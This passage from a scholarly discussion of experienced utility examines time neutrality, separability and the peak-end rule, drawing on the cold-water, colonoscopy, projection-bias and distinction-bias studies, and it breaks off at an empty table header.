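If an episode's value is an integral, it depends only on the total time spent at each level, not on the order of the moments. Ten minutes at −5 followed by twenty at −1 are as bad as the same minutes in reverse. Kahneman and colleagues call this time neutrality and apply it to whole sequences of episodes. To value two medical procedures on different days, they join the two profiles and drop the time in between. They measure each profile in "stopwatch time", which starts at zero when the episode starts, so the date doesn't affect the value.

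This leaves no room for discounting, the practice of giving future outcomes less weight the further away they are. Suppose a man can have two hours at +1 tonight at the price of one hour at −4 in ten years' time. The plain sum is −2. If he takes 10 percent off for each year of delay, the bad hour shrinks to

−4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ −1.4,

and the bargain comes out at about +0.6. Most economists regard such discounting as compatible with rationality, though others dispute this. Kahneman and colleagues think economists tolerate it because they look only at decisions. A person who is deciding stands at a particular date, from which tonight looks larger than the distant future. Total utility has no such viewpoint, because anyone who knows the whole profile can calculate it at any date and get the same answer.

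That argument explains why the theory is neutral about time, but it does not prove that discounting is a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues build time neutrality into the theory by removing the dates from the profiles. The axiom of neutral stretches also excludes discounting. Putting a neutral hour before a pleasant one delays the pleasure, which someone who discounts will count as a small loss, but under the axiom nothing is lost. Kahneman and colleagues accept that other models of total utility are possible, and claim only that time neutrality seems the most appropriate for experience.

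Mitrouchev doubts that it is always appropriate to give every moment equal weight. He imagines a man who feels −2 when he gets up for work and +7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. The man may want to give the +7 extra weight because he cares more about his evenings than his mornings. Mitrouchev contrasts this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit argued that the day of the week is no reason to prefer the greater pain, and that caring less about pains more than a year away is just as arbitrary. He did allow that a person could have good reasons to accept the worse of two pains, such as penance or the wish to become tougher.

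Mitrouchev asks whether people always need a reason to weight times differently. But the cat owner in his example does not seem to need an exception to time neutrality. If the owner cares more about the evening because it feels better, the rating of +7 already reflects that. If he cares about it for some other reason, such as loyalty to the cat, he is rejecting feeling as the only standard, which is a different objection.

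### Whether moments can be judged separately

Kahneman and colleagues call separability the crucial axiom for their results, but they admit that it is unreasonable if the parts of an episode are events. For example, whether a strenuous walk or a book is the better way to spend an afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. The walk therefore has no fixed value that could be added to the value of any morning.

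They answer that the parts being added up are feelings, not events. A walk gets a low rating after a morning of tennis, when it feels exhausting, and a high one after a morning at the computer, when it feels refreshing. Each moment's rating already includes the effects of what came before it and any hope or dread about what is coming, so these effects don't need to be counted again when the ratings are added up.

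Mitrouchev presses the point with a football match and a beer:

| | Football | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, then beer | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Beer, then football | −3 | 5 | 2 |

He asks how the order can fail to affect total utility if it makes a difference of 11. But the two rows differ in the feelings they contain as well as in their order, and the 1997 theory accepts that their totals differ. Separability and time neutrality require only that a 6 followed by a 7 be worth as much as a 7 followed by a 6, if each lasts equally long.

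Kahneman later defended the view that the order of pleasures does not matter in itself, using an example that Mitrouchev reports. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and then $10,000, and dies suddenly soon afterwards. It was better for him to win the small prize first, because $500 would have been a disappointment after $10,000. But if we know only that he had two pleasures before he died, one much greater than the other, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev finds it unclear what the death adds to the example, since the prizes matter to the man while he is alive. It plausibly rules out later effects, such as years of pleasant or bitter memories, that would otherwise influence our judgment.

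Mitrouchev proposes limiting separability to episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. The axiom doesn't require this limit, but a researcher might need it when combining ratings from separate occasions. Someone who measured the pleasure of a beer on Monday and of a football match on Thursday could not add the two numbers to predict the pleasure of having both on Saturday, and would instead need ratings taken as the two happened in sequence.

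The defence of separability therefore requires ratings that capture everything relevant about each moment. If the order of moments seems to matter in some case, a defender can reply that the ratings must have missed something. Read, who examined when experience can serve as a standard, doubts that researchers can obtain ratings this complete. A guest asked at a party how happy she is may report how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical result. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

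Read also argues that an episode can be judged by its own total only if it would contribute the same amount to any life in which it might occur. A party fails this condition because people look forward to it and remember it. Including the anticipation and memories in the episode helps, but some effects always remain outside unless the episode is extended to include the whole life. Read could not think of any episode that is fully independent of the rest of a life. He provisionally concludes that there may be very few cases, or none, in which total utility can show a choice to be wrong.

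This conclusion is probably too strong for a comparison between two options. Separability means that effects both options share cancel out, so a researcher needs to follow only the effects that differ. If a patient would feel the same worry in the week before either of two procedures and the same relief afterwards, the researcher can leave out the worry and the relief. The differences may be small for two brief and similar procedures, but for two careers they would include most of what happens afterwards.

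### The shape of a life

Even a perfect record of every moment might leave out something that matters. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and leads through years of struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and declines into disaster and a miserable old age. Suppose that five successive periods of fifteen years have these average ratings:

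- Improving life: −4, −1, 2, 4, 6
- Declining life: 6, 4, 2, −1, −4

The sums are equal. If feeling is steady within each period, they stay equal whatever *v* is, because both people spend the same amount of time at each level. Yet Velleman thinks most people would consider the improving life better. Philosophers use the name "shape of a life hypothesis" for the view that an upward slope makes a life better, and Dorsey (2015) considers this view plausible in its own right.

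Velleman thinks that the value of a success depends on how it relates to the rest of a life, not simply on how late it comes. He imagines a politician who could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and who knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would have no preference until he learned that the later success would crown a long climb and the earlier one would come before a fall. The cause of the success matters too. An election victory after years of effort shows that the effort was worthwhile, whereas a lottery win that makes the politician equally happy leaves the effort pointless. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may lead to happiness with the same partner or to divorce and an equally happy second marriage. Velleman holds that only the first outcome redeems the bad years, even if every day feels as good in both cases.

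A defender of summation can reply that the sums were never equal. Velleman anticipates one version of this reply, that people silently assume adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's. He doubts it, since people who prefer the improving life say simply that it is better for a life to get better. Hersch and Weltman offer a more thorough version. They count a person's well-being at a moment as including the significance that her past gives to the present and what she can expect of the future. On their account, success is more valuable after a hard childhood, and it adds more to every moment that follows. The improving life therefore has the larger sum, which is the verdict most people want.

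A defender of the experienced-utility test can use only part of this reply. Hersch and Weltman allow a person's past to make a moment better even if she never thinks about that past and feels no different. Instant utility cannot include a benefit that nobody feels, but it can include her pride when she remembers the struggle, her relief that it is over, and the bitterness of someone who remembers better days. In most real lives, such feelings would make an improving life more pleasant than a declining one with the same events. If a researcher counted all of these feelings and the two lives still came out exactly equal, the defender could accept that they are equally good as far as feeling goes. Anyone who still preferred the improving life would be valuing something other than experience.

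The preference for improvement also has a strange consequence when people can act on it. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, points out that a person can give her life an upward slope by making its beginning worse, for example by leaving parties early and choosing slightly duller books throughout her youth. It seems absurd that she has any reason to do this, even a weak one. Fletcher finds it contrived to answer that the slope has value but never enough to make up for the lost pleasure.

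Fletcher still rejects simple addition, and proposes that the last part of a life counts for more than the other parts. One of his examples is a choice between two vets for a dog. The first gives the dog a painful vaccination halfway through its life, which the dog forgets at once, and later a painless death. The second gives it a painless vaccination and a painful death. Fletcher thinks a loving owner has some reason to prefer the first vet. This example challenges time neutrality more directly than Velleman's do, because a dog has no career to redeem and the case is only about pain. The intuition might still be unreliable, since people remember endings vividly and an owner may be thinking partly of what she herself would have to remember.

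Both objections apply mainly to whole lives, where adding up moments is already problematic. Kahneman and colleagues assume that the scale of instant utility keeps the same meaning across everything being compared, and they concede that this probably fails between infancy and adulthood. Velleman's examples are careers and marriages, which have a story that later events can change. Fletcher limits his claim to the end of a life, which he compares to the end of a novel because it can spoil the whole book in a way that the end of a chapter does not. Holding a hand in cold water for ninety seconds has almost no story for later events to change, and it does not come at the end of a life.

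## Remembered experience and choices that prolong pain

The cold-water experiment is the best-known evidence for the third premise, that some choices are predictably worse than an available alternative. Most volunteers chose to repeat the longer of two painful immersions, apparently because they remembered it as milder.

Two findings about remembered utility help explain this choice. The first is the peak-end rule: people's overall evaluation of an episode is close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one. The second is duration neglect: the length of the episode has little effect on that evaluation. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give the example of a course of painful injections. If the pain of each injection is added up, nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the two extra ones. Someone who followed the peak-end rule and found every injection equally painful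 would remember the two courses as equally bad.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave 32 male students two trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C without telling him. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one. All expected a third trial, and before it was due they chose which of the first two to repeat.

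During both trials, the students showed how much discomfort they felt by turning a control that lit between 0 and 14 red lights. The first minute felt almost the same in both, with an average rating of 8.44 at the end of the short trial and 8.34 at the same point in the long one.

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial. None would have done so if they had simply wanted as little pain as possible. For 21 students, pain fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, when the water was warmer, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only 5 of them chose it. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because the long trial had a better ending only for students who felt the improvement.

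The 1993 paper reports that pain fell by an average of 2.65 points across all 32 students. For the 21 who felt a clear improvement, Kahneman and colleagues' 1997 paper gives average pain levels of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. The two reports are consistent, since a fall of 4.1 points for 21 students and no change for the other 11 would give an average fall of about 2.7.

These levels allow a rough comparison of total pain with remembered pain. If pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute of each trial and then fell steadily to 4.4 in the long trial, the extra half-minute averaged 6.45. It therefore added 30 × 6.45 = 193.5 pain-seconds, where one pain-second is one point of pain for one second.

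| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Final pain | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Total pain, in pain-seconds | 510 | 703.5 |
| Average of worst and final pain | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Average pain over the whole trial | 8.5 | 7.8 |

The long trial contains 38 percent more pain than the short one but has the better peak-end score. The exact totals assume steady pain, but by temporal monotonicity the long trial is worse overall as long as its last 30 seconds hurt.

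The lights might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so the experimenters repeated the study without them. Of 37 new subjects, 24 (65 percent) chose the long trial. Across the two groups, 46 of 69 people chose it. If subjects didn't care and picked at random, a majority that large, in either direction, would occur less than once in a hundred times.

After choosing, the 32 students compared the two trials. On average, they rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, less cold at its worst and easier to cope with. Kahneman and colleagues call these judgments "simply wrong", since the long trial included everything in the short one and more. Yet 17 of the students knew that the long trial was longer, while nine noticed no difference and six thought it was shorter. One student compared the durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

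The experimenters conclude that the students' preference for the long trial was a mistake. The students didn't mention any advantage that would make up for the extra pain. According to the 1997 paper, they took their hands out as soon as they could, never described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, and felt stronger relief after the short trial. The experimenters also doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds at 14°C would turn down a dry towel and keep his hand in the slowly warming water.

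### Films, sounds and the pain of strangers

The cold-water experiment followed several studies in which people evaluated episodes without choosing which to repeat. In the simplest, by Carol Varey and Kahneman, subjects read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort. The worst and final ratings together explained 94 percent of the variation in the subjects' judgments, and duration explained only a further 3 percent.

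Fredrickson and Kahneman then had people evaluate their own experience, in the study with sixteen film clips and a sliding knob. Each clip had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long one of about two minutes, with similar content throughout. Each person saw the short version of half the clips and the long version of the rest. The average of a viewer's peak and final ratings correlated with the viewer's overall evaluation at .77 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for this average, duration had almost no relation to the evaluations, with correlations of .06 and −.02.

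Viewers could have taken "how much discomfort did you experience?" as a question about the worst moment, so in a second experiment the researchers asked viewers to help compile a videotape for future subjects. For the unpleasant tape, they ranked the clips to minimize the overall unpleasantness for most people who would watch it. Duration had no effect on the rankings, even though a two-minute film of an amputation should be a worse choice than a 45-second one.

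Duration can seem to affect how people remember an experience when the real cause is a change in intensity. People's discomfort tended to grow as an unpleasant clip went on, so the longer versions reached worse peaks and got worse evaluations. Length no longer correlated with remembered discomfort once the researchers accounted for peaks and endings. Likewise, a long wait in the cold may leave a worse memory than a short one because the last ten minutes are the coldest.

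Charles Schreiber and Kahneman studied choice again using unpleasant sounds. In one pair, the first sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the second was the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. After hearing both, people tended to choose the longer one to hear again. The pattern persisted over ten decisions, five of which offered a long sound against a short one, so repeated practice didn't correct the preference. The choice is an error only if the quieter four seconds were still worse than silence, which is less obvious for a sound at 66 decibels than for a hand in cold water.

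Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people construct a representative moment from an episode, a collage in which the peak and the end are prominent, and judge the whole episode by how they feel about that moment. A moment has no length, so duration does not affect the judgment unless something draws attention to it. Similarly, rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues point out that natural selection favours memories that help an animal to survive and reproduce, which need not be the memories that would give it the most pleasure over its life.

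### Colonoscopies

Short films and sounds are artificial, so Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in the Toronto patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes. The average of a patient's worst and final pain correlated .67 with the patient's later rating of total pain, while the length of the procedure correlated only .03. The results were similar when patients ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant events, such as stubbing a toe, and when they said whether they would prefer another colonoscopy or a barium enema.

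These patients had procedures of different lengths for medical reasons, so the study couldn't show what adding a milder ending would do. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003) tested this in a randomized trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The clinical staff learned each patient's group only at the final stage of the procedure, so they couldn't treat the groups differently before then. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

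The extended procedure left slightly better memories:

| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Overall discomfort, rated afterwards (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Patients who ranked it worst of all | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

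Chance could easily explain the raw difference in return visits. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and what the doctors found. After adjustment, the odds of returning were 41 percent higher in the extended group (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 96 percent), an increase that would raise a 48 percent chance of returning to about 57 percent. But the researchers chose these three factors because the factors predicted returns in this sample, so the adjusted result is weaker evidence than a significant difference in the raw rates would have been. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes the return rates as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.

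The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves how patients remember the procedure, but it doesn't directly show that those patients had more total pain. Extended procedures lasted 27.6 minutes on average and standard ones 26.8. Multiplying these times by each group's average pain gives about 97 pain-minutes for the extended procedure and 99 for the standard one. An extra minute of mild discomfort adds so little to the total that ordinary differences between patients can hide it. Patients in the extended group still seem to have had more pain than necessary, because each could have had the instrument removed sooner.

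The results also support duration neglect more strongly than the peak-end rule. Patients' ratings afterwards correlated .56 with their average pain during the procedure, .44 with their worst pain and .33 with their final pain. If worst and final pain were unrelated, the best combination of the two would correlate √(.44² + .33²) = .55 with the ratings, so the average did at least as well. Duration correlated only .10 with the ratings, even though longer procedures were no milder per minute and therefore usually involved more pain in total.

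### How far the peak-end rule extends

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 estimates from research on the peak-end rule. Peaks and ends together had an average correlation of .58 with people's overall evaluations, and duration had essentially no effect. The first and least intense parts of an experience mattered less than peaks and ends. However, the average across the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end rule did.

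*Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes duration neglect as a sign that people average the parts of an experience instead of adding them. In many of the studies, averaging and the peak-end rule make the same prediction. The long cold-water trial, for example, had both a lower average level of pain and a better ending. Varey and Kahneman's example favours the peak-end rule more clearly. Adding a final 4 to the series 2-5-8 lowers the average only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6. The larger drop fits better with subjects' judgment that the longer series was much less unpleasant.

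In 2016, Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis replicated findings that seem to show a special effect of an experience's last moments, but they found evidence that other processes produce these results. They argue that people do not give part of an experience extra weight merely because it comes last.

It matters little for the experienced-utility test which of these accounts is right. If people judge pain by its average, adding mild pain to severe pain will still improve their memory of the episode, so either rule can lead them to prefer an option with more pain. The test relies on the finding that memory neglects duration, which has firmer support than the claim that peaks and endings have special weight.

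Duration neglect has limits too. Kahneman and colleagues warned in 1997 that their experiments used short episodes in which people were passive and had only one kind of feeling, either pleasant or unpleasant. Li and Lapate (2022) mixed pleasant and unpleasant images and found a peak-end effect without duration neglect. Duration may also count when it is surprising. Kahneman and colleagues thought people would probably notice if an episode lasted much longer or shorter than expected, as when a ten-minute appointment takes two hours.

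People seem to judge whole days differently. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) summarizes research that used the day reconstruction method in three national samples. The best predictor of how people evaluated a day was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and the end of the day had little influence. This makes sense if a day doesn't have one clear ending. Someone who argued with a colleague, had dinner with friends and then spent twenty minutes getting ready for bed has little reason to judge the day by those last twenty minutes.

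That pattern still isn't the same as adding up the feelings, because a weighted average accounts for how long each feeling lasted within a day but not for how long the whole experience lasted. A person could evaluate every day of a two-week holiday accurately and still rate the holiday no higher than a one-week holiday that was just as pleasant. This is a problem only when the options differ in length, so it doesn't affect comparisons between single days.

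Even for short experiences, the results depend on what researchers offer people. An earlier study found that people are less satisfied with a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than with the first gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah, 2019) reports three attempts to replicate this finding, with 988 participants aged 2 to 97. No age group showed the effect. Two gifts are easy to count, so people may just notice that they have more.

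Evaluations also depend on when people are asked. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, had participants open boxes of objects worth different amounts, as if at a garage sale. The boxes had the same total value, but the best objects came early in some and late in others. Over nine studies with 569 people, preferences among the boxes depended on when the valuable objects appeared and when the researchers asked. The 2026 paper on outpatient care recounts a finding that peaks and ends predict evaluations less well after somewhere between three and seven weeks, when people rely more on what they know about such events in general. The change may come later for severe pain, since worst and final pain still predicted the Toronto patients' evaluations after a month.

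Wording also matters in studies of daily life. Using experience sampling, Back and co-authors (2025) found that the effects of peaks and ends depended on whether they asked for a global judgment or a more specific one, and on whether a "peak" meant a single moment, a day or a week. A researcher who can choose among these definitions has more chances to find support for the peak-end rule.

*Affective integration in climate change communication* reviews newer experiments that found peak and end effects with pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks. The evidence as a whole supports using the peak-end rule for brief unpleasant episodes that people evaluate soon afterwards. It gives much less reason to expect that people will misjudge a job or a marriage by focusing on its worst and last days.

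### Whether people choose by memory

A distorted memory leads to a bad choice only if people rely on it when they choose. In the cold-water experiment, students' choices correlated .80 with their judgments of which trial had caused more discomfort and only .16 with their judgments of which had lasted longer. But the students made these judgments after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice. Kahneman and colleagues think the pressure to do this was weak, since most students who chose the long trial did not persuade themselves that it was short.

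The colonoscopy trial avoids this problem because patients evaluated the procedure long before deciding whether to have another. Those who remembered it as worse were less likely to return. Of the patients who ranked it as the worst of the eight unpleasant experiences, 45 percent later had another colonoscopy, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. Memory was only one influence, since patients with abnormal findings were much more likely to return whatever they remembered.

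A 2003 study of spring-break trips by Derrick Wirtz, Justin Kruger, Christie Scollon and Ed Diener supports the same conclusion. They asked students about their feelings before, during and after the trip. How students remembered the trip directly predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, but how they had felt during it did not. The study measured the desire to repeat the trip, not actual bookings, and because memories were not randomly assigned, it cannot establish that they caused that desire. Still, it is hard to see what else the students could have relied on, since someone deciding whether to return to a beach cannot feel last year's sunburn and boredom again.

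In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and colleagues showed subjects hypothetical pain profiles of a short and a long trial side by side, and almost everyone chose the short one. But when subjects rated such profiles one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule and gave the longer profile the better rating.

This contrast makes the charge of error more persuasive. People accept that extra pain makes an episode worse, and they apply this principle when the comparison is in front of them, so researchers are not imposing a strange standard on them. The contrast also suggests a practical remedy. Instead of asking which experience was worse, someone could ask how long each one lasted and how it felt on average, which Kahneman and colleagues recommend for improving estimates of total utility. The student who muttered about his choice seems to have reached the same conclusion by comparing the durations.

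### When a better memory might repay the pain

The most serious defence of choosing the long trial is that people have to live with their memories. Remembering is itself an experience that can be pleasant or unpleasant. If a man winces every time he thinks of the short trial but hardly minds thinking of the long one, choosing the long trial could give him more total utility even though the trial itself hurts more.

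This defence keeps experience as the standard. Kahneman and colleagues already allow an outcome to include later episodes, such as the slide shows after a safari, so they cannot exclude later memories on principle. They conclude that the students chose the long trial because they disliked its memory less, not because they were willing to suffer for a better one. This motive doesn't undermine the defence, because the experienced-utility test compares what the options yield, and an option can turn out well for reasons the person never considered.

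Whether a better memory repays the pain is therefore a question about quantities. Let *P* be the extra pain in the longer episode. Suppose that the person later recalls the episode *n* times for *d* seconds each, and that each recollection of the longer episode feels better by *b* points than a recollection of the shorter one would. Leaving aside other effects, the longer episode is worth choosing only if

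*n* × *d* × *b* > *P*.

To apply this, researchers would need to record how often each memory comes to mind, how long it lasts and how it feels. They would also need to measure dread before similar events, since a patient with a bad memory of one colonoscopy may be miserable for a week before the next. A suitable study would randomly assign people to the shorter or longer episode, then use experience sampling for weeks or months. The cold-water and colonoscopy studies asked people to evaluate a past episode, not how it felt to remember it. The two can differ, since someone can rate a night in a leaking tent as dreadful and still enjoy telling the story for years.

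In the colonoscopy case, the defence could succeed. An extra minute at a pain level of 1.7 adds 1.7 pain-minutes. If the better memory reduced a patient's dread before the next procedure by half a point, it would offset the added pain in less than four minutes. The patient might also return for an examination that finds a cancer early, which could matter far more than either the pain or the memory. But the trial did not measure dread, and its evidence on return visits is weak.

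Even a favourable total would not settle what doctors should do. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, describes the problem as a choice between causing patients more pain and leaving them with a worse opinion of the episode. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a memory, but that patients who had experienced both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should prevail. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Armitage objects mainly to the secrecy, because patients would regard prolonged pain as important information. Telling them might remove the benefit, but nobody has tested whether it does. Pain relief at the worst moment could improve both the experience and the memory, so a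 doctor who can offer it may not have to choose between them.

Better memories are a much weaker defence of choosing the longer trial in the cold-water experiment. The long trial adds 193.5 pain-seconds for a typical student who felt the water's warming. Suppose that recalling the short trial causes him one point of discomfort for five seconds, and recalling the long one causes half a point for the same time. Each recollection of the long trial is then 2.5 pain-seconds less unpleasant, so he would have to recall it 78 times to make up for the added pain. Few people think that often about having held a hand in cold water for a minute, and those who do may find the memory amusing rather than unpleasant.

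The choice also gave him little control over his memories, because he had already been through both trials and would remember both whatever he picked. Repeating the long one could improve only his memory of the third trial. It offered no medical benefit, and he had little reason to dread another visit to the laboratory. The short trial also had the advantage of stronger relief afterwards. Anyone defending the long trial as the better choice would have to find a later benefit large enough to outweigh half a minute of pain.

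## Mistaken forecasts and wanting without enjoyment

The volunteers in the cold-water experiment had felt both trials before they chose between them. In most decisions, people have less information. Someone who accepts a job abroad or buys a sofa relies on predicted utility, a belief about how the outcome will feel, which can be wrong. People may also want something more than they enjoy it, even when they predict their enjoyment correctly. Either way, they can end up with less total utility than another option would have given them.

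Economists have long disagreed about how well people predict what they will like. Kahneman and colleagues contrast Gary Becker, whose models assume that people foresee how consumption will change their tastes, with Tibor Scitovsky, who argued in 1976 that American consumers invest too much in comforts and too little in pleasures. Scitovsky had no measurements of enjoyment, so he had to appeal to readers' intuitions. In experiments published in 1992, Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people repeatedly eat ice cream or yogurt, or listen to music, for a week. The participants could not predict how their liking would change.

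A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. Suppose a woman expects to rate a week in Lisbon 9 and a week in Bruges 5, but would actually rate them 7 and 6. She exaggerates the difference but still picks the better week. Her mistake harms her only if she gives up too much for Lisbon, for example by putting up with an overnight journey so miserable that it outweighs the extra point.

In *Utility Maximization and Experienced Utility* (2006), Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler collected situations in which people tend to predict badly how an outcome will feel. The evidence varies in strength. Some researchers compared people's forecasts with how they felt when the outcome occurred. Others recorded only choices, and inferred a mistake because people chose differently at different times.

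### Choosing for a future appetite

People who shop when they are hungry often buy more food than they later want. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this kind of error projection bias. In their model, a forecast lies between how the outcome will feel in the future state and how it would feel in the present one:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state.

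If α is 0, the forecast is accurate. If α is 1, the person assumes that the future will feel exactly like the present. Suppose that a plate of lasagne is worth 8 to a man when he is hungry and 2 when he is full. If he is hungry now, will be full this evening and has an α of 0.4, he predicts

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4,

which is more than twice what the lasagne will be worth to him.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) looked for this effect among 200 employees of Amsterdam firms. They offered each employee a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something less healthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. They asked some people straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and promised delivery at one of the same two times. When they returned a week later, they let everyone choose again. The second-choice numbers in this table are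 approximate because they come from the percentages of people who switched.

| Appetite at the first choice | Appetite at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 | about 46 of 50 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 of 50 | about 44 of 50 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 of 50 | about 41 of 50 |
| Full | Full | 13 of 50 | about 35 of 50 |

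The employees took their future appetite into account, since those who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks. But as projection bias predicts, their appetite at the time of the first choice also influenced their choice, although it would not affect how a snack tasted a week later.

Read and van Leeuwen recorded choices, not enjoyment, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone enjoyed a snack less as a result. Even the direction of the mistake is unclear. Of the 22 hungry employees who chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full, none switched to fruit when the time came. If people's choices on the day show what they will enjoy, the hungry employees predicted better than the full ones.

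The largest change in the table is the move towards unhealthy snacks on the day. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched, compared with about 5 of the 101 who had chosen something unhealthy. Read and van Leeuwen don't attribute this to bad forecasting. Employees who were hungry on both occasions already wanted chocolate when they chose in advance, so they knew what that was like, but they still chose more fruit for next week than for now. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

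They explain the switch with a model in which people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In their numerical example, a healthy option yields 25 units of utility at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one yields 100 each time. A person counts later utility at half its value. When choosing on the spot, she values the options at

- healthy: 25 + ½ × 200 = 125
- unhealthy: 100 + ½ × 100 = 150

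and takes the unhealthy one. If she chooses in advance, everything lies in the future, so she halves all the figures and prefers the healthy option by 112.5 to 100. Total utility gives every moment the same weight and favours the healthy option by 225 to 200. On these figures the choice made on the spot is an error, even though the person predicts every consequence correctly.

But the figures are invented, and other figures would reverse the conclusion. If the healthy option yielded 150 later instead of 200, its total would be only 175, and the people who switched would have been right. If a person chooses inconsistently, and the options would feel the same whichever way she chose, then at least one of her two choices fails to maximize her total utility, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one.

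Two other studies come closer to measuring the later experience. Read and Loewenstein found that people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found that customers were about 4 percent more likely to return cold-weather clothing if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. A return is still a choice, but customers make it after the cold day has passed and with the item in hand.

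### Comparing in the shop and living with one option

Kahneman and Thaler use a thought experiment from the psychologist Christopher Hsee. A man is choosing between two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price. One pair sounds slightly better but is ugly. In the shop he switches back and forth between them, hears the difference and buys the ugly pair. At home he has no other speakers to compare them with, so he no longer notices the better sound, but he sees the ugly cabinets every day.

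*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) develops this into a general theory. People often choose by joint evaluation, with several options in view, and then live with the outcome in separate evaluation, with only one. Any difference in quantity is easy to see when options are side by side, but people who see only one option can usually tell whether it is good or bad, not exactly how good. Hsee and Zhang therefore expect people to exaggerate the effect of differences in amount, such as a salary of $70,000 instead of $60,000, but don't expect the same exaggeration for differences in kind, such as a tedious job instead of an interesting one. Someone comparing two job offers may then take the tedious job for the extra money and be less happy.

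To test this, they asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students considered four possible results together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others considered only one result. Students who saw all four predicted an average happiness of 3.34 if 80 people bought the book and 8.54 if 240 did. Among those who saw only one, the averages were 7.14 and 7.86. Seeing the results together increased the difference from 0.72 points to 5.20, mostly by making 80 sales seem disappointing.

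In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and reproduced the main result for the poems. *Distinction Bias*, FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed, so the other experiment presumably gave a less clear result. Because nobody in the poem study sold any poems, even a successful replication compares two ways of imagining an event rather than a forecast with an experience.

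In *Consuming experience*, Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) measured both predicted and actual enjoyment. Some Harvard students predicted how much they would enjoy eating potato crisps, while others ate the crisps and rated them on a 143-millimetre line. In two experiments, the students also ate, or imagined eating, either chocolate or sardines. In a third, the room contained either a selection of chocolate or foods such as sardines, Spam and tinned haggis, which nobody ate or mentioned. The table gives the average rating of the crisps in each case.

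| When the other food appeared | Forecasters, better food | Forecasters, worse food | Eaters, better food | Eaters, worse food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
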